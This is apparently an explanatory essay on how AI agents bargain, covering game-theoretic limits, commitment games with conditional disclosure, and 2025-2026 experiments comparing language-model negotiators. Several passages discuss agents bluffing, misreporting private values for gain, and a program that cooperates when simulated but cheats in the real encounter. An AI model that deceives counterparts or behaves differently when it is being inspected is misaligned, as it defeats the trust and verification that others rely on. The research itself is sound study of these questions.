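The agents discussed so far know what each item is worth to them. Larson and Sandholm note in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that agents often have to work this out, and that how they direct their effort then becomes part of their strategy. Their earlier paper, *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), models such a negotiation. In this model, computing doesn't reduce the agents' payoffs, but they can do only a fixed amount of it before a deadline.

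Suppose Alice and Bob run delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their vans and parcels. Until a deadline, each can work on its own routes, on the other's, or on a joint plan. Alice then makes one final offer, which Bob can only accept or refuse. Bob should therefore spend all its time on its own routes, because improving them raises what it gets if it refuses. Suppose Bob finds a plan worth $45 this way. If Alice has time to find either a plan for its own routes worth $50 or a joint plan worth $100, it should work on the joint plan, offer Bob $45 and keep $55.

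Now suppose the joint problem is harder, and in the same time Alice can find only a joint plan worth $90. After paying Bob, Alice would keep $45, so it works on its own routes instead and the companies never pool. A joint plan worth $100 still exists and would have benefited both, but neither had time to find it. A joint problem is usually larger than the individual problems it combines, so as the agents' affairs become more complicated, joint plans may be the first thing they give up.

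In the example, Alice knows in advance how good each plan will be. If progress is uncertain, Alice may do best to switch several times between problems, and even to work on Bob's routes to estimate the lowest offer Bob would accept. Larson and Sandholm give a method for finding Alice's best schedule, but its running time can grow exponentially with the square of the number of computing steps Alice has to allocate, so finding the schedule could take far longer than carrying it out.

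### Predicting an equal

More ability may not help a negotiator who has to predict the other side if the other side is just as complex.

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly choose between two radio channels and can't talk. Both gain in each round in which they choose the same channel. Each thinks that the other will always choose channel 1, always choose channel 2, or toss a coin every time. A good plan for each is then to guess in the first round and afterwards stick with whatever the other chose first. But if Alice starts on channel 1 and Bob on channel 2, they swap channels after the first round and never match. Alice has seen Bob choose channel 2 once and channel 1 ever since. Only the coin-toss theory fits, and neither channel is better against a coin toss, so Alice sees no reason to change.

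The example comes from Nachbar, who studied what happens when both players predict each other and choose their best replies. In the channel game, the best reply was a copying strategy that neither agent had considered. If the agents added copying strategies to their list, the best reply to the longer list would be more complex still. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs don't favour particular strategies in advance will each pick one that the other had ruled out. The theorem covers a repeated version of the concert game, however patient the players are. But Nachbar shows only that players may fail to predict each other, not that they probably will, and grants that in a case like the channel game one might expect them to find a way to communicate.

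In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some chance to what the other agent will actually do. In infinitely repeated games, agents with such beliefs who always choose their best reply eventually come close to an equilibrium. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that an agent that learns this way usually has to be more powerful than its environment. This can't be true of both agents when each is part of the other's environment.

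Leike and colleagues solved the problem for idealised agents that can consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, giving each answer half the time. The program is then equally likely to output 1 or 0, and neither answer is wrong.

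No computer can run such an oracle exactly. A program can get closer and closer, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed parts of the proof that the 2016 paper had left open. They explain that the oracle selects one consistent set of mutual predictions, which all the players know. This does some of the agents' coordination for them, and two agents built by rival developers might have no such shared set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to ideal agents that also predict their own behaviour.

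These results show that equals can in principle predict each other, but not that they will reach a good bargain. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two agents with a grain of truth play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They may cooperate forever, or they may both end up defecting forever, each correctly predicting that the other will defect.

Deception could similarly keep pace with detection. Better reasoning would help Alice see through Bob's bluffs, but it would also help Bob bluff more convincingly. If both abilities improve at the same rate, Alice may be fooled as often as before, and nobody has shown that detection must improve faster.

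### How large an advantage has to be

Given how hard it is to predict an equal, an agent may need to be more complex than another to exploit it. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) works out how much more complex for very simple players. Each player is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. The games are *zero-sum*, so whatever one player wins, the other loses.

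In the game of odds and evens, one player wins if both choose the same number and the other wins if they differ. Ben-Porath proved that when two machines play many rounds, the result approaches what they could secure in a single round as both machines grow, which here means winning half the time. This holds even if one machine has as many states as the square or cube of the other's number, so a much larger machine can't count on working out the smaller one's pattern and winning nearly every round. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* shows that a player needs about 2ⁿ states to beat every machine with n states in all but a limited number of rounds. Beating every 30-state machine this way takes about a billion states, and the number doubles with each state the weaker machine adds.

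An agent that falls slightly behind can therefore stay hard to exploit fairly easily, which counts against the idea that agents must match every improvement in their rivals or lose everything. However, the weaker machine protects itself by being unpredictable, which is much less useful in bargaining. If Bob can't tell what Alice will demand, the two are more likely to make incompatible demands and lose the whole surplus. Real negotiators also differ in more than memory. In TERMS-Bench, for example, models in identical positions won quite different shares of the surplus.

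### Why the ability to make peace may come late

Even if agents can eventually prove their intentions and bind themselves to agreements, they might have dangerous conflicts first. Clifton gives three reasons they might fail to solve problems of secrecy and trust.

Early systems might be able to do great harm before they can redesign themselves, examine another agent's workings or foresee where their own reasoning will lead. For example, Alice might be able to wreck Bob's data centres years before it can build a successor that both of them trust. During those years, the agents would be little better than people at making believable promises, but could do more damage by breaking them.

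Competition could also discourage agents from building what they need for peace. Suppose Alice could make itself easy to inspect, but the work would take a year of computing time, and Bob would use the same amount to gain strength. Alice might put off the work, and Bob might do the same for the same reason. Clifton thinks this is most likely in the early stages of a world with several powerful AIs.

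The third reason could apply even to very advanced agents. Clifton imagines large AI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on too many factors to describe briefly. One civilisation might be able to learn how another would respond to a threat only by running resource-intensive simulations of it in many situations. Even then, it might be unable to verify that the other had revealed its real motives.

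Only the last of the three describes a difficulty that can grow with capability itself. The first two describe delays, which better technology or an agreement between developers could shorten, but a delay would still be enough to cause a war or lock in a bad agreement. Clifton notes that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict by emboldening agents to make more threats, even if perfect credibility and openness would remove the problem.

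It's less clear that complexity must keep honest disclosure from working. Alice doesn't have to understand everything about Bob, only what affects the deal. Bob might also use one part of itself to make agreements and keep that part simple enough to inspect, as a large company can authorize one department to sign contracts. But this works only if the simple part controls the rest of Bob, and verifying that could be as hard as understanding all of Bob.

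### Deals that are good enough

The mathematical results on search seem less of an obstacle if agents don't need the best possible answer. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether computational limits will keep AI weak, argues that proofs of difficulty usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case. Agents can instead accept an approximation, use randomness, rely on typical cases being easier than the worst ones, or change the problem.

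Finding the shortest delivery route, for example, is a hard problem in general, and a van with 40 stops can visit them in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders. Yet by 2007, according to the essay, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Larson and Sandholm's delivery companies could use a plan that close to optimal to pool their vans and lose almost nothing. The essay adds that small advantages can have large consequences, so an agent can benefit from being better at a hard problem without solving it completely.

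This reply doesn't fully answer Nisan and Segal, who also proved limits on approximation. For some patterns of preferences, even doing better on average than selling everything as one bundle takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. Agents avoid these limits only if their preferences are simpler than the worst case, as many are. If the items are substitutes in a precise sense, one price per item is enough, so 30 items need 30 prices instead of a billion. If the items are identical, such as hours on one cluster, agents can get as close as they like to the best division with very few messages. For a given accuracy, a million hours would need only about twice as many messages as a thousand.

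An intermediate case is when each item adds less value the more an agent already has. Finding the exact best division can still take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. But two agents dividing 30 items can secure at least half the maximum total value by going through the items one at a time and giving each to whichever agent gains more from it at that point, which requires them to announce only 60 numbers.

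Agents can likewise abandon the rule that made small trades difficult, so Bob can sell both processors together. But larger trades give the agents more options to consider. Ten agents with 30 items have 270 possible one-item transfers at any moment, but 10³⁰ possible ways to distribute the items. They could limit the search by using standard packages that have worked before.

A fixed price removes even more work. Suppose a market sells an hour of computing at $50 and forbids haggling. A seller whose costs are $30 and a buyer who values the hour at $60 will trade. A seller whose costs are $55 and a buyer who values the hour at $80 won't, which wastes a possible gain of $25. The agents lose some good deals, but they don't need to guess each other's limits and can't get into a contest of threats over the price.

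A mediator can reduce the number of conversations. Ten agents that each report to one mediator need ten channels instead of 45. But a mediator can't avoid Nisan and Segal's limits, which apply to every procedure, and the agents have to agree on a mediator they trust. Merging the agents would leave only one negotiation, but more would depend on it.

The results on bundles and trades concern finding the best deal. An agent doesn't have to examine millions of packages to find one that both sides prefer to war, so complexity by itself is more likely to waste gains than to cause a conflict. It becomes dangerous when it hides the agents' fallback positions from each other, because Alice may then insist on terms that Bob would rather fight than accept.

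### When demands would win

Negotiating demands would outrun capability in the absolute sense if interactions among issues grew faster than agents' ability to handle them. In Nisan and Segal's hardest cases, each new item doubles the work. Agents whose capacity doubled every year could then handle one more item each year, and would fall behind if their negotiations gained two items a year. The items would also have to interact in ways that no package, price list or approximation captures well. Agents that design their own institutions have reason to avoid such arrangements, so this seems more likely in a few very large settlements than in everyday trade.

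For demands to outrun capability in the relative sense, bluffing, concealment and surprise would have to improve faster than detection and proof. If they only kept pace, agents might put more and more resources into the contest without changing who wins, though this could still use up much of the surplus. The agents would also have to be unable to stop, perhaps because each feared that the other would secretly continue.

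Simpler rules would not help agents that disagree about which rule to use. If each agent commits to the rule that favours it, they will fail to coordinate, as in the concert game, even if both rules are easy to understand.

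## Whether agents can overcome private information

Even agents that agree on a rule such as Nash's may lack the facts they need to apply it, because each gains by exaggerating what it would get without a deal. Optimists expect capable agents to discover these facts or prove them to each other. If they can't, agents will keep missing good deals even when both sides bargain perfectly.

### Risk and reward

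Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost Alice 0.1, so she can expect 0.4 from it. Bob's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3, and only he knows which. He can expect 0.45 from a fight if his cost is 0.05, but only 0.2 if it is 0.3.

If Alice makes a single final demand, it has two sensible choices. Bob will always accept a demand for 0.55. Bob will accept a demand for 0.8 only if its cost is high, and will otherwise fight. If h is the chance that Bob's cost is high, the bolder demand is worth

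0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.4h

to Alice. This is more than 0.55 whenever h is above 37.5%, so Alice then takes the risk, and ends up in a fight every time Bob's cost turns out to be low. With h at 50%, Alice gains 0.05 on average by being bold, while Bob loses 0.125. The difference is what they waste by fighting. Alice could have had peace every time and has made no mistake in giving it up.

Bob's word that its cost is low wouldn't be convincing, because Bob would say the same if its cost were high. Being believed would then raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.45. Fearon proved for a similar model that costless announcements leave the risk of war unchanged, provided that the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. Signals can be informative if a bluffer would lose too much by sending them, and Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties. Here, a Bob with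 a high cost would gain 0.25 by passing for one with a low cost, so a convincing signal would have to reduce a bluffer's payoff by more than that.

Alice could also try to infer Bob's cost from other evidence, but getting slightly better at this can make a fight more likely. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a high cost at 30% and makes the safe demand, which avoids a fight. Then it learns to read Bob a little better, so that its estimate will be either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. Whenever the estimate is 50%, Alice makes the bolder demand and is wrong half the time, so the overall chance of a fight rises from zero to 25%. That chance would return to zero if Alice could always identify Bob's cost, but agents that improve gradually may first have to pass through a stage in which fights are more likely.

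Making offers faster may help more. Suppose a fight unfolds gradually and Alice can change its demand at any moment. If Bob refuses a demand of 0.8, Alice will infer that Bob's cost of fighting is probably low and will want to ask for less at once. A Bob with a high cost can foresee this and refuse too, so Alice gains little by starting high. When only the cost of fighting is secret, very fast offers can make the fight very short, but they don't help if the first blow is decisive.

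Agents may also disagree about who would win. If two sides are dividing $100, a fight costs each of them $20, and both feel certain of victory, neither will accept less than $80. Fearon considers three sources of such disagreement. Emotion may bias leaders, for example by convincing them that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts with identical facts may also reach different conclusions because war is complicated. More capable agents should make fewer errors of both kinds. The third source is each side's secrets, such as its plans or what its allies will do. A good reasoner will realise that the other side may be confident because of a secret, but still won't know what the secret is.

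### A limit on every procedure

A safe deal always exists in the example of the fight, but in an ordinary sale the parties may have no procedure that finds every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible object.

When a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other, no way of bargaining can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then. This result assumes that the two values are independent and that each can fall anywhere within a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. The result also assumes that every extra dollar matters as much to the parties as the last, that neither will take part if it expects to lose by it, and that nobody else contributes money.

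The theorem covers every procedure, including those that nobody has invented. Suppose both sides in a negotiation use their best strategies. A trusted program could instead ask each side for its value, work out what that side would have done in the negotiation, and impose the same result. Neither side could gain by lying to the program, because lying would amount to switching away from its best strategy in the original talks. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no program can both make honesty each side's best strategy and be fully efficient.

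Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an hour of computing at somewhere between $0 and $1, with every value equally likely. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, their combined gain would average 1/6 of a dollar. A buyer that reported a value of $0.70 would then trade 70% of the time. A buyer whose true value was $0.80 could make the same report, pay the same price, and gain an average of 7 cents (0.10 × 0.7) more than the $0.70 buyer. To remove its reason to underreport, the procedure has to leave it at least that much better off than the $0.70 buyer.

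Adding up these steps from zero shows that a buyer with value v must gain v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that each side will be honest only if it receives the entire gain from trade. Together they would need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to provide the other 1/6 as a subsidy.

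The best feasible procedure yields 9/64 of a dollar on average, about 84% of the full amount. It leads to a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 cents above the seller's. A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $0.30 asks for $0.45 and a buyer with a value of $0.50 offers about $0.42, so they miss a gain of 20 cents. Across all possible values, buyers and sellers miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, although these are the trades with the least to gain.

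*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with a fixed price of $0.50 that each side can only accept or reject. Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a profit-maximizing broker through which the two sides must trade. The broker would arrange a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 50 cents.

| Procedure | Average gain from trade | Share of the full gain |
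|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever it is worthwhile | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible bargaining | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $0.50 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 1/12 | 50% |

Bargaining skill can't raise the 84% limit. A skilled agent may get a larger share of the gain when bargaining with a less skilled one, but two excellent negotiators still have at most 9/64 to share. That is only 1/64 more than they would get from the fixed price, which requires no skill. Kang and Vondrák show that when both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the average value secures at least half of the full gain.

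Skill at concealment can even reduce the agents' total gain. Two agents that honestly named their values in the price game would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer with a value of $0.80 facing an honest seller can raise its average gain from 16 cents to 21 by offering $0.53 instead of $0.80. Developers might still train agents to be honest. The theorem doesn't rule out full efficiency between honest agents, because it assumes that each agent will misreport its value whenever that increases its gain. But each owner would have a reason to want an agent that misreports.

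The limit also depends on the theorem's other conditions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that even a small chance of values in between brings the problem back. According to the textbook chapter, efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are related or if the parties can trade continuous quantities, and the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as a market gains buyers and sellers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) finds further exceptions when the parties don't value money in the simple way the theorem assumes. A market with many traders would solve much of the problem for everyday purchases of computing time, but not for a settlement between two powerful agents.

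### When secrecy unravels

The traders in the theorem can lie without being caught. If they could prove their values, nobody would have to pay them to be honest. The economists Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that being able to prove private information can be enough to make people reveal it.

Suppose Bob is selling a used processor, which is equally likely to be worth $100, $80, $60 or $40, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. Without proof, Bob gets $70. If proof is free, Bob will prove the quality of a $100 processor. Buyers will then expect an unproven one to be worth $60 on average, so Bob will also prove the quality of an $80 one. Now an unproven processor is worth $50 on average, so he will prove the quality of a $60 one too. Only the $40 processor is left, and buyers can infer its quality from the lack of proof. Economists call this *unravelling*. Similarly,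 if Bob could prove in a dispute that his cost of fighting is low but doesn't, Alice could assume that it is high.

The result can change when proof costs money, say $15. If buyers assume that any unproven processor is the worst kind, a seller whose processor is worth $60 will pay for proof and keep $45 rather than accept $40. If buyers assume that an unproven processor is equally likely to be worth $60 or $40, the seller can get $50 without proof and won't pay for it. Either assumption is correct given how the seller responds to it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) also finds that full and partial disclosure can both be stable. Full disclosure is possible only if what a party proves is always worth at least as much as the proof costs.

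In some settings, even a tiny cost of certification stops parties from disclosing what they know. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers parties that hide how old their information is. The older it is, the less a further delay matters, so those with the oldest information won't pay anything to certify its age. Unravelling can also fail when Alice doesn't know whether Bob has any proof to give, because Bob might be silent only because it can't prove anything. This could be common while some AI agents are much easier to inspect than others.

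Bob also needs to gain something from disclosure. In the dispute over the prize, a tough Bob can get 0.45 by fighting. If it proves that it is tough, Alice will demand 0.55, leaving Bob with the same 0.45 and keeping everything they save by not fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the other side would use what a party discloses to hold that party to its outside option. In some equilibria, the party with the secret does as well as if it could choose a rule in advance about what to reveal, but in others it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

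The unravelling argument works best when everyone would like to be mistaken for someone stronger. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a proof that unravelling is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to be mistaken for the next. There is such a cycle if a weak Bob wants to look strong and a strong Bob wants to look weak, perhaps to launch a surprise attack. Alice then can't tell what Bob's silence means.

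### Conditional disclosure

Sometimes a party can't prove one fact without revealing another. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could attack.

Suppose Bob would win a war against Alice with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob is strong, so it offers Bob 0.2, the least that a weak Bob would accept. A strong Bob expects 0.5 from war, so it rejects the offer and fights. Inspectors could show Alice that Bob is strong, but they would also reveal which of two places is Bob's weak point. If Alice attacks the right place, it gains 0.05 and Bob loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong one, it loses 0.1, so it won't guess. A strong Bob that admitted inspectors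 would be offered 0.5 but would then lose 0.2 when Alice attacked its weak point, so it keeps them out and goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for Bob to make disclosure conditional. Bob commits to revealing everything if Alice has committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. If Alice has made no such commitment, Bob reveals nothing. These are the results with Alice's payoff first, for two divisions that the agents might agree on:

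| | Bob is strong | Bob is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.3, 0.5 (war) | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Each gets its chance of winning | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Alice keeps all the savings | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |

More generally, each agent submits a commitment that can respond to the other's. If the two match, the agents reveal their private information and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits something else, the other reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that this can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect while being punished, including efficient ones. For the computing hour, the buyer and seller could reveal their values and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's was higher. They would gain the full 1/6, because the plan no longer relies on reports they could falsify.

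Conditional disclosure can also help when there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a contest in which two firms spend money to win a prize. The bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Each firm values the prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. In one equilibrium, both keep their values secret even though they could prove them for free. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 then spends 0.32 and gains 0.32 on average. If both firms revealed their values on condition that the one with the lower value spent nothing, the one with the higher value could win by spending a token amount. The average gain for a firm that values the prize at 0.8 would rise to almost 0.64. Averaged over all possible values, the firms lose about half of what they could have gained when they keep their values secret.

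### What the result assumes

DiGiovanni and Clifton show that an efficient equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to choose it. In the war example, Alice prefers the division in which it keeps all the savings, and Bob prefers the one based on the chances of winning. If each commits to its favourite, the commitments don't match and their private information stays hidden. Disclosure therefore can't fix incompatible commitments, and the agents have to choose their commitments before they learn the facts.

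Alice may also prefer secrecy to some efficient plans. With a 30% chance that Bob is strong, Alice expects 0.65 if nothing is disclosed and 0.61 from the division based on the chances of winning. Alice would agree to that division only to avoid a punishment such as war, which would leave it with 0.51. Bob could commit to war without expecting to lose by it, since even a weak Bob expects as much from war as from Alice's offer of 0.2.

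The proof requires the agents to start with the same beliefs about what each of them might be like. Torges's work on priors suggests that agents with different training may not share such beliefs. The proof also requires a source of random numbers that both agents trust, and a form of disclosure that lets an agent refuse to reveal its strength but not convincingly fake it.

Exact matching would be as fragile here as in the simplest version of program equilibrium. The published version of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) replaces it with programs that each simulate the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, and the shared random numbers make them do this together. This leaves them slightly open to exploitation,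 but if the chance is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The programs must also be unable to detect how many layers of simulation they are in. Otherwise, a program could cooperate whenever another program simulated it, then cheat in the real encounter.

### Showing the true code

Suppose Bob sends Alice the code for a fair and trustworthy negotiator. Alice can study every line and still not know whether this is the program that controls Bob's weapons or money. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle and add that, if the code is genuine, Alice may be able to read Bob's secrets from it before revealing any of her own.

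They suggest two ways to protect the secrets. Bob could keep its strategy and private information in separate modules and show Alice only the strategy. Or both agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what each agent's commitments require, and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. No mediator would have to judge the dispute, though both agents would have to trust the box.

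These proposals do more to protect secrets than to detect fakes. Inspecting an honest copy of Bob in the box is of little use to Alice if the Bob outside is different. Some existing technology could help. Certain processors can sign a digital statement identifying the program they have loaded. If Alice trusts the manufacturer, it could use this statement to compare the copy with what is running on Bob's machine. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular program produced a particular answer without revealing the program, although for a large neural network this takes far more computing than producing the answer.

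Even after a perfect check of one machine, Alice would still need to know what else Bob controls, such as an offline copy with different instructions, and whether Bob has an owner who can overrule its promises. As with bluffing, greater capability might help Bob fake the evidence as much as it helps Alice check it.

Many useful facts are easier to verify than an agent's code. Bob can prove that it has another buyer by showing a signed contract, or that it can pay by putting the money in escrow. Inspectors can count its computer chips. If Alice could verify Bob's military strength without finding the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough to prevent the war in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. The hardest facts to prove are about the agent itself, such as how much it minds a fight or whether it would keep a promise after getting what it wanted. Clifton points out that even an agent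 with an explicit utility function might find it hard to prove how much weight peace has in that function.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe conditional disclosure as an "idealized standard" that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet. They also warn that agents from different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments. Agents that first meet in a crisis would have little chance to fix this, but their developers could agree earlier on how an agent should state its commitments and how others can check them.

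## Whether more capable models reach better agreements

Agents that can't prove their private information have to negotiate with ordinary offers and arguments, as language models already do. If models get better at this just by becoming more capable, as optimists expect, developers don't need to work on bargaining skill separately. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared weaker and stronger models in tens of thousands of negotiations and found that capability helps a great deal with some parts of negotiating but surprisingly little with others.

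### Avoiding bad deals

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the closest comparison with bargaining theory. It reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither gets anything without a deal.

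With high demand, the best order is 80 units. Demand sometimes falls short, so the buyer would sell about 76 of them on average and take in about $4,560. The units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves about $2,160 for the two sides to divide. The buyer can expect to lose money if it pays more than $4,560, and the seller is certain to lose money if it accepts less than $2,400.

In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself. These are the results for three tiers of capability, with surplus as a percentage of the most the two sides could have gained:

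| Tier | Models | Surplus realised | Surplus after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Every model had instructions to reject contracts that would lose it money. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before answering, still agreed to loss-making contracts in 36% and 20% of their negotiations, respectively. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason first, did so in 2.9%. In most of the loss-making contracts, the buyer overpaid. A buyer has to average over uncertain demand to know what an order is worth, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. The two models that don't reason are also the oldest in the study, so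 the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

Capability made less difference among the deals in which nobody lost money. Together, all the factors that Liang and Xu varied explain only about 7% of the variation in how much surplus these deals realised, and capability accounts for two-thirds of that 7%.

### The cost of slow agreement

Liang and Xu also calculated what ideal bargainers would do in the same position, using a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. Ideal bargainers would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98, and the strongest tier was the slowest at 3.25.

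Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. An ideal seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the reply reveals the level of demand. As sellers, the models made opening offers that averaged about 60 units, halfway between the two best orders.

In the main experiment, each round of delay reduced a deal's value to a party by between 10% and 60%, depending on how patient Liang and Xu made that party. Delay reduced the surplus by 21% when both sides were patient and by 34% when the buyer was very impatient. It also eliminated the stronger models' lead, as the table shows. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the weakest tier, kept 79% of the possible surplus because it settled quickly, while Qwen3-Max, from the strongest tier, kept 51%.

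How much this matters depends on how much the parties lose by waiting. A round takes language models a few seconds, so their owners may lose almost nothing, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The models also took some account of the penalty for delay, averaging 3.39 rounds when the prompt included it and 4.02 when it didn't. Slow agreement would be a more serious weakness in a crisis, where damage builds up while the parties talk.

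### Who gets the larger share

Capability was a poor guide to how the models divided the surplus. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then had the three makers' strongest models play each other in both roles:

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
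| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max found good deals but gave away most of the gain when selling. It usually replied by adding a margin to its costs. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. Of the three models, it departed furthest from the theoretical benchmark as a buyer, and it also won the most. An agent can therefore profit by departing from equilibrium if its opponents don't play their equilibrium strategies either.

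Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker predicts how the surplus is divided better than its capability does. Part of their evidence comes from games in which each of the nine models played a copy of itself. Only the three strongest models, which are roughly equal in capability, played against another maker's model. Those matches show that similarly capable models can bargain very differently, but they don't show that a much more capable model would lose to a weak one from another company. When two OpenAI models played each other, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 52% when it bought from it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Project Deal, a marketplace where Claude models traded its employees' belongings.

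Patience affected the division much more than either maker or capability did, as Rubinstein's theory would suggest, but less than Liang and Xu's benchmark predicts. The benchmark gives a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller about 13% of the surplus, but models in that position got 40%. With the positions reversed, the benchmark gives the buyer 91%, but the models got 71%. All nine models reached more even splits than the benchmark, so the side with the advantage gave up part of it.

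An owner can change this by giving the agent a patience setting that differs from the owner's actual patience. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers when the prompt made them less patient than the owner. GPT-5-mini gained $234 per negotiation. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, which inflates these gains, but changing a single number in the prompt clearly made a large difference.

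### Models that ignore their position

Older and smaller models made much worse use of their advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a buyer would pay up to $235,000 for a house and a seller would accept anything above $225,000. People in an earlier study with the same limits typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each negotiating with a copy of itself, typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The model sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

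Shah and colleagues then gave one side better alternatives and more time, which should have moved the price in that side's favour. When the buyer was in a strong position, o4-mini's typical price rose from about $226,000 to $235,000, the worst possible result for the buyer. It was also $235,000 when the seller was in a weak position. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whichever side had the advantage.

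Shah and colleagues say that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, all from OpenAI. The nine models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to differences in patience, in the right direction but too weakly. These results make it unlikely that every language model fails to respond to its bargaining position, but they don't prove that models have improved at doing so, because the two experiments used different kinds of advantage.

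### Models against trained negotiators

A single contract with two terms leaves little room for creative trades. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate the job offer on which pairs of business students had realised 87% of the joint value. They also tested each model with a *scaffold*, a set of extra prompts that makes it keep track of what each side seems to want and plan its next move. These are the average shares of the joint value for six of the models, each negotiating with a copy of itself:

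| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% | 86% |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 did clearly better than the students, and six of the 13 models did clearly worse. With the scaffold, no model did clearly worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaffolding helps weaker models a lot and the strongest ones little.

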